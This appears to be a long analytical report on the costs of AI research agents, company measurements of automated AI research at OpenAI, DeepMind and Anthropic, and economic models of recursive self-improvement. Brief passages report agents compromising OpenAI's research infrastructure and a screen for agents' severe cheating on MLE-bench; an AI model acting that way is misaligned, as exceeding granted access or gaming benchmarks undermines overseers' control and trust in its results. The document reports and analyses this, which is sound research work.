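A full evaluation on MLE-bench takes far more computing time. In the standard setup, each of the 75 competitions gets 24 hours on one GPU, so one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. The three passes that Chan and colleagues recommend take 5,400 GPU-hours, or 225 days on a single GPU. Each dollar in the hourly price of renting a GPU adds $5,400 to the bill. Three passes through only the 22 low-complexity competitions take 1,584 GPU-hours.

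Zhu and colleagues gave ML-Master 2.0 two GPUs per task, which raises each pass through the benchmark from 1,800 GPU-hours to 3,600. They took competing agents' scores from the public results because rerunning them would have cost too much. Expense is probably also one reason developers run many of their ablations only once.

### Prices of other agents

A run with an expensive model can cost hundreds of dollars. *Praxist* reports that running a baseline agent on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, using Claude Opus 4.8 with the largest reasoning allowance, cost $38,370. That is about $512 per competition, nearly 300 times the token bill for Jin and colleagues' agent. A screen for severe cheating left five competitions without a score, so each accepted score cost $548 on average.

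That agent could also run up to eight experiments at once, each on its own H100. Its time limits were 24 hours for 70 competitions and 36 hours for the other five, for a maximum of 14,880 GPU-hours. If the $38,370 covers only the model, then even with all eight GPUs in constant use, they would cost more than the model only if each rented for more than $2.58 an hour. The GPU can easily be the larger expense with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it may not be with a model as expensive as this one.

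*ScienceFlow* counts only the money spent on the model until an agent's first medal-winning solution, or over the whole run if the agent wins no medal. This shows how quickly the agent finds a good solution, but a user would usually pay more. Suppose an agent spends $1 an hour for 24 hours and first reaches medal quality after four. The recorded cost is $4, but the agent gets no signal to stop then, so the user pays $24. The agent may still submit a worse solution at the end.

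METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted the cost of experiments as well as tokens when it compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. In most of METR's six runs, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, so the full cost was between three and ten times the token bill. METR considers its set-up inefficient because the agents had constant access to four H100 machines and ran many experiments.

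METR also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person would achieve a larger improvement than an agent for the same money. From interviews with two contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, at which the agent and a person would each achieve an improvement of about 1.2%. The human estimate covers only labour, while the agents' costs include experiments, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents.

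### OpenAI's spending on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports much larger sums for everyday research. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In mid-August, according to an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, those figures were more than $600 and more than $7,000. The median rose about fourfold in about two months.

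ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) cites an index of token prices in the wider market that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. If the prices of the models OpenAI's researchers used had not risen, their token use must have grown at least as fast as their spending.

| Daily use at OpenAI, October 2026 | Equivalent runs of Jin and colleagues' agent without insights | Equivalent runs of the Opus 4.8 baseline | Equivalent hours of work at METR's $150 rate |
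|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, $2,400 | about 1,400 | about 5 | 16 |
| 90th percentile, $23,000 | about 13,400 | about 45 | 153 |

At METR's rate, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200, half of what the median researcher's agents cost. But OpenAI values the tokens at the prices its customers pay, and supplying them to its own staff presumably costs less. The true cost to OpenAI also includes the value of whatever else it could have done with the computing power, such as training models or serving customers.

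OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare with the price of a run. They cover researchers' use of agents for all kinds of work, including fixing infrastructure and watching training runs. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher. The figures leave out salaries and the computing time for experiments that agents launch. The total can't be calculated from the median and the 90th percentile, because a few very heavy users could account for much of it.

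### Cost per useful result

A cheap run is a bad buy if it rarely produces a model that someone can use. A rough formula that includes all five kinds of cost is

cost per useful result = (T + G + H + B/N) / p

T is the cost of tokens, G of GPU time, H of human checking, and B of the case bank. N is the number of runs that share the case bank, and p is the proportion of runs that produce a useful result. Dividing by p adds the cost of failed runs.

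A skill-mode run of Jin and colleagues' agent costs $1.88 for tokens, $2.43 for the GPU and $9.03 for its share of the cost of insights, spread over 100 runs. If an engineer spent half an hour checking each result, at METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would add $75. If half the results were useful, each useful result would cost (1.88 + 2.43 + 9.03 + 75) / 0.5, or about $177, of which tokens account for only 2%.

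If checking a run costs $75, cheap runs lose most of their price advantage. DS-Agent's deployment run with GPT-4 then costs $75.14 in total, and its development run costs $76.60. The development run costs less per useful result if it raises the chance of one from, say, 80% to 82%.

Kim and colleagues' comparison also changes when cost is measured per medal. In their test on eight competitions, HASTE used 22% more output tokens with matching skills than with no skills, but 24% fewer per medal, because it won eight medals instead of five. Leakage in that test probably makes the saving look too large. On the full set of 22 competitions, HASTE won its 17 medals in 35 runs, including 13 retries. At up to 12 GPU-hours per run, that is at most 420 GPU-hours, or about 25 per medal.

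METR's runs show why p has to come from a separate check. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up training, but the gains disappeared when METR tested their final programs again, so the money spent on those runs produced no speedup. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70% of contributions good enough to merge under the maintainer's standards. If each contribution costs the same, this raises the cost of a usable one by about 43%, not counting the cost of checking.

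People also spend time helping agents during the work, and the token bill doesn't include that time. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The formula applies only if the person checking can recognise a bad result. An engineer who trusted the validation score of the electricity forecast that relied on missing data would have deployed a failing program. Half an hour of checking which data would be available on the day costs as much as the tokens for about 44 runs, but a supplier that bought electricity using those forecasts could lose far more.

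## Measurements of automated research inside AI companies

AI companies can observe agents doing the research that benchmarks only approximate. In 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released figures on how their staff use agents, how much of the work the agents do alone, or how fast new models improve. The speed of improvement matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is the hardest to attribute to the agents.

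### How OpenAI estimates success

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI calculates the system's success rates from records of everyday work. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and uses another agent to classify each task's outcome from the evidence it finds. The published rates leave out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain.

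In November, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

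| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which lets a finished model answer requests | 25% |

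The broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure may include some of the narrower tasks. An agent that monitors a run mostly has to read measurements and notice when something goes wrong. Serving code has to work inside a large existing system and run fast, which probably explains part of the gap.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rates in either direction. Suppose the classifier cannot tell whether agents succeeded in a third of the tasks, and they succeeded in 46% of the others. The true rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded. The classifier may also accept work that a person would reject. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers told the company that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

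OpenAI also measures how long agents run. One agent-workday is eight hours of agent activity, so a researcher who runs four agents for two hours uses one. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, it used 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The August and October figures have different denominators, but if researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday (5.7 × 7/5).

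These hours include failed attempts, so they measure effort rather than results. Other records suggest the agents were useful. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown.

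### Researchers choose which tasks to delegate

Part of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from changes in the tasks that researchers gave to agents, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that in both months agents succeed in 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and that all these tasks would take a person three hours. If 10% of the delegated tasks are routine in March, the overall rate is

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%

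If researchers learn what agents are good at and 65% of the tasks are routine by October, the rate becomes

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20% = 46%

The agents have not improved at all, but their success rate has almost doubled.

OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. Between January and August, agents' output grew noticeably in technical help and in monitoring runs, which had the two highest success rates in the table. If these made up a growing share of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the overall success rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. But researchers also began delegating higher-level work, which would tend to lower that rate.

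One correction is to keep the mix of tasks fixed:

standardised rate = Σ w × s

Here w is a category's share of the tasks in March, s is its success rate in October, and the sum runs over all categories. In the invented example, the sum for October is 24%, the same as in March. The correction fails if the tasks within a category also become easier. A more reliable test would give the March and October agents the same tasks.

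Selection can bias a controlled experiment too. METR (2026) asked software developers to submit tasks for a study of how much AI speeds up their work. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore left out tasks where AI would have helped a great deal, and METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is likely too low. OpenAI's figures are probably too high as estimates for research as a whole, because they omit tasks that researchers never thought worth giving to an agent.

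### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI sorts agents' work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, measured in tokens. This measure understates planning, because a decision about what to study takes far fewer tokens than the code to study it.

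OpenAI gathered more direct evidence by interviewing researchers about where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

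Such accounts depend on memory, and the second pretraining example shows how hard it can be to assign credit. They are consistent with the staff's view that people are better than agents at judging which ideas deserve a test. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage.

To gauge how much researchers valued their agents, OpenAI also asked 101 staff what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them (1/0.6). This estimate assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, and it relies on answers to a hypothetical question.

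In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researcher can still direct the model and correct its mistakes, so this preference does not mean that the model could replace the engineer.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system, then restored it with tighter controls. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

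In August, early evidence of strong hacking abilities in the Astra model led OpenAI to restrict it further. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore mostly moved research to other models rather than reducing it. OpenAI also documented 77% more workweeks of safety and alignment research in September than in January, through new hires and transfers from other teams.

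### Google DeepMind found no clear speed-up

In its October safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of AI research from start to finish, and rated the risk from such a speed-up as low for now. It based this partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

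AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. Both figures can be true because an agent can write most of the lines in a change while a person decides what it should do and corrects it. People checked every change before release. They also still chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed training problems.

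DeepMind also tracks the average progress of its models on 92 tests. Its index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a moderate one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that the 217-page safety report often gave scores without enough explanation to tell what they meant.

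Google's leaders have made stronger claims about the role of AI. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

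Kavukcuoglu may have had models newer than Argon in mind. AI could also do a large part of the work without speeding up progress, for instance if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The public statements include no measurements, and executives have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful. In the safety report, the company has the opposite incentive, because a finding of low risk makes a model easier to release. Neither the 12 interviews nor the index can rule out a modest effect.

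### Anthropic's code counts and staff surveys

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, its language model, wrote much of that code, while the engineers directed and reviewed it. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the count does not measure quality.

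Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A simple economic model shows what is at stake:

research output = codeᵃ × other workᵇ, with a + b = 1

If other work stays the same and code increases eightfold, output increases by a factor of 8ᵃ. That factor is 2 if a is one third and about 1.2 if a is 0.1. If the new code is also longer or less useful than the old, the amount of useful code has increased less than eightfold, and the estimate is lower still.

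Anthropic has also asked its staff how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts a later result and recommends surveying staff who understand the different meanings of "speed-up". For example, a researcher who can make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but may not be ten times as productive, since the extra charts may not be needed.

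By October, staff in informal polls estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little effort. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose that staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model and that waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%. If the staff work went 12 times as fast, the total time would fall to

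0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

and progress would only double.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, code and staffing, and conducted about 15 interviews.

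The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was about 1.7, and that newer, unreleased models raised it.

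METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Most of the gain came from AI assisting people, not from agents working independently, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more.

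The indexes of the three companies allow only a loose comparison:

| Company | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 points a year | 16.4 points a year | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month | 0.118 points a month | 1.3, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic | Rate before October 2025 | Rate since October 2025 | 1.9 |

OpenAI's ratio is the least informative because it compares estimates made differently. The 14 points are Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024, while the 16.4 points are OpenAI's own estimate for the period since August 2025 and include private tests. All three ratios assume that each additional point represents the same amount of progress. If points become easier to gain as models improve, the index will rise faster even if research has not sped up. METR says its estimate could be too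 high because the tests are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and agreed that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement and a promise that the company would publish its own analysis.

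In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it was less certain in the confidential version. Its best guess there was a speed-up factor slightly under 2, which it suspected was too high, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

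### Automated research on alignment failures

Anthropic has also tested agents on a narrower problem, and the result is easier to interpret. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to make small open-weight models behave better. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

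If each failure can be measured, an agent can propose a change, train the model, see whether the failure becomes less common and try again, discarding ideas that don't work. When experiments take little compute and the measure is sound, an agent can therefore produce good results even if it is poor at judging untested proposals, as models were in Baig and colleagues' test.

An unsound measure would mislead the agent. Suppose a sycophancy test asks questions where the user states a wrong answer, and scores a model by how often it agrees, with lower being better. A model trained to contradict everyone would get a perfect score. The test also needs questions where the user is right, and a separate check that the model hasn't become less useful. Researchers have to design these tests and checks before the agents start. If nobody knows how to detect a kind of deception, researchers can't give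 an agent a score to improve.

Comparing the agents' best methods with people's ideas also favours whoever can make more attempts. Fresh test data would remove most of that bias, but would not show whether methods developed on small models also work on the much larger ones that companies release.

### How this work compares with Kaggle competitions

The alignment experiments are more like Kaggle than the other research described here, because the agent has a fixed goal and a score and can make many attempts. Much of the work at OpenAI lacks at least one of these features. An agent that wins medals in 70% of MLE-bench competitions usually writes a fairly small program from scratch, while an engineer who changes serving code has to avoid breaking software that many other people depend on. The 25% success rate for serving code suggests that skill at competitions does not fully carry over to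 this kind of work.

Agents at OpenAI also did badly at building environments for training and testing models, succeeding in 29% of tasks. An environment includes the problems a model must solve and the program that scores its answers, both of which the organisers supply in a Kaggle competition. An agent that cannot build environments reliably still depends on people to turn a vague research goal into something it can optimise.

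Monitoring a training run more closely resembles Kaggle work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent rescued a good idea by reading its training log, and agents at OpenAI presumably use the same skill to monitor much larger runs. But a success rate at OpenAI cannot be compared with a medal rate, because the classifier checks only whether the agent completed what a researcher asked for.

None of the three companies seems to have published a measurement of how much its agents gain from reusing stored past work. The nearest figure comes from a study of how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of users use skills, which in Codex are shareable instructions for complex workflows, whereas HASTE writes its own skills. The study did not measure whether skills help. OpenAI could test this by turning them off in randomly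 chosen sessions, as Stocker did with his case bank, and comparing success rates on the same kinds of task.

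## Economic models and forecasts of faster AI research

When agents take over part of AI research, the work as a whole speeds up only by the time they save. Computer engineers have long used Amdahl's formula to calculate this kind of gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the accelerated work took, and s is how many times faster that work has become. If agents do half the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If they do nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, it is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Even with infinitely fast agents, the speed-ups would be only 2 and 10.

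In the second example, the tenth of the work that agents can't do takes up 53% of the new total time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

### From engineering tasks to research

The formula holds only if the steps follow one another. When an experiment is already running while someone writes the code for the next one, faster coding may save no time at all. The faster work also has to be as good as the work it replaces. Suppose agents do half the work ten times as fast, but people then check the results, which takes them a fifth as long as doing that half used to take. The total time is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.65 of the original, and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

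The share of time, f, is also easy to overestimate. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but writing code may take only a small part of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works.

Much of the rest is deciding what to try and when to give up. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. These researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and mostly responded to problems found in their own automated reviews by adding caveats.

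Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, which doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment. People may therefore still have to do the hardest part of research, even when an agent can win Kaggle medals.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that a research result always needs the same mix of work, but a team might make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. Economists measure how easily one kind can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra work of one kind cannot replace any of the other. When σ is above 1, the team could get by with very little of one kind if it had enough of the other.

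Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most that a fixed number of people could produce with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can rise by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, this is the same limit as in Amdahl's formula. With σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from a model by Epoch AI, the limit is much higher:

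| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 367 |

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks within AI research. Tadepalli takes the value from models of the wider economy and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible, so the same degree of automation could produce a large speed-up or an enormous one.

### Whether cheap labour can replace experiments

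Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and agents don't supply any. If labour becomes cheap but computing power stays scarce, researchers might design better experiments, skip ideas that are likely to fail and test others on smaller models. How much this could make up for the shortage of computing power is one of the main disputes about self-improving AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms with these equations:

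dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ sets the importance of computing power, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

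The table shows how much research effort F grows when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, with γ set to 0.5 for illustration.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. If raw computing power is what matters, this gives σ = 2.58, so labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

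The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

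We cannot tell from these data which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

Epoch AI argued that a software-driven acceleration might last only until computing power ran short, because inputs elsewhere in the economy often can't easily replace each other. It said it knew of no good estimate of how easily they can do so in AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument as the main objection to a long acceleration. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's equations allow explosive growth only when φ is above 1. Human researchers could then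 cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Whether each improvement makes the next harder

AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Later gains may take more effort, but better software also lets the same computers do more research. Economists compare the two effects by calculating the returns to research:

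r = λ / (1 − φ)

The returns to software research can be measured as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Efficiency has doubled when new algorithms reach the same performance with half the computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines these efficiency gains with growth in computing power in a single measure, "effective compute".

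Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, parallel work causes no duplication (λ = 1), and more labour can fully make up for the lack of extra computing power. Each doubling of efficiency then changes the pace by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r). If the first doubling takes six months, later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months |
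| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months |

Progress keeps accelerating if the returns to software R&D are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms from Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR.

Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below. Tadepalli compares his own with those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2024 study of chess programs by Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

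| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

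These figures depend on how they account for the computing power that experiments need. If σ is 1, the condition for an explosion becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1. Ho and Whitfill put γ, the weight of computing power, at about two thirds, which cuts the returns to about a third. Their highest estimate then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold of 1. Forethought's 1.2 already includes an adjustment for scarce computing power, so dividing it by three would count the scarcity twice.

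The measured gains may also have come from sources that agents can't easily speed up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much past progress came from better data and a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. With a fixed supply of computing power, those changes would help less than they have in the past. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the main assumptions directly, for example by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams.

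Returns should fall as software approaches the limit of what the hardware allows, but *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* notes that they could stay high for a while if current systems are far from that limit.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli argues that a single measure of AI progress hides the important difference between becoming more efficient at existing tasks and taking on new ones. If AI only becomes more efficient, people remain the bottleneck on everything else, while new abilities without greater efficiency spread the same computing power over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

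Tadepalli estimates that the computing power language models need to do the same work falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Research staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The returns are the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

For new abilities, he uses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from larger training runs, he gets returns of 3.45. The horizon could double as slowly as about every 450 days and still meet this condition.

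Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only efficiency fell short in another 37%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

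Using the time horizon means assuming that tasks of the same length are equally easy to automate, but OpenAI's success rates differ widely between kinds of work. If the remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than length, Tadepalli's second condition is less likely to hold than it seems. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions. The first omission makes an explosion look more likely than it should, and the second has the opposite effect.

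METR (2026) summarises *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. The economists considered shortages of data, experiments and computing power, and the possibility that AI improves at research without improving much at anything else. They found no overwhelming evidence that any of these would stop an acceleration, and could not rule out a long and rapid one. The most uncertain link in their model is how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as AI becomes more capable.

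### What case-based agents save

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, agents that kept their earlier work mostly reached a good solution sooner, but their lead had nearly disappeared by the deadline. The value of such an early lead depends on how long the experiments take.

Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to write a first working program and 10 minutes to run its experiments. If a retrieved case halves the writing time, the total falls from 30 minutes to 20, a 1.5-fold speed-up. If the writing instead takes eight hours and the training run takes three weeks, halving the writing time reduces the total from 512 hours to 508, a speed-up of less than 1%.

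For long training runs, a case saves much more time if it prevents a failure. If half of all attempts succeed and a team repeats the work until one does, the expected time is 21.3 days divided by 0.5, or about 43 days. Raising the success rate to 60% cuts this to about 36 days, a saving of about a week. The real saving would be smaller, because engineers watch long runs and stop many of the bad ones early.

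Researchers usually test ideas on small models before a large run, so a case bank could help most at that stage. If a fifth of a team's small experiments repeat known failures, and the bank lets the team skip them all, the same computing power covers 25% more new experiments (1/0.8). Stored knowledge would then replace some experiments, which is the kind of substitution Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* offers some support, since records of past experiments helped its models find better improvements with a fixed number of new experiments.

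A 25% gain of this kind would raise the pace of research once. The pace would keep rising only if the case bank became more useful as it grew, fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of making new discoveries.

### Shared case banks

The argument that gains from case banks could compound is strongest when many teams share one. If ten teams share a bank, every case one team adds helps the other nine, which might otherwise each have to discover the same dead ends.

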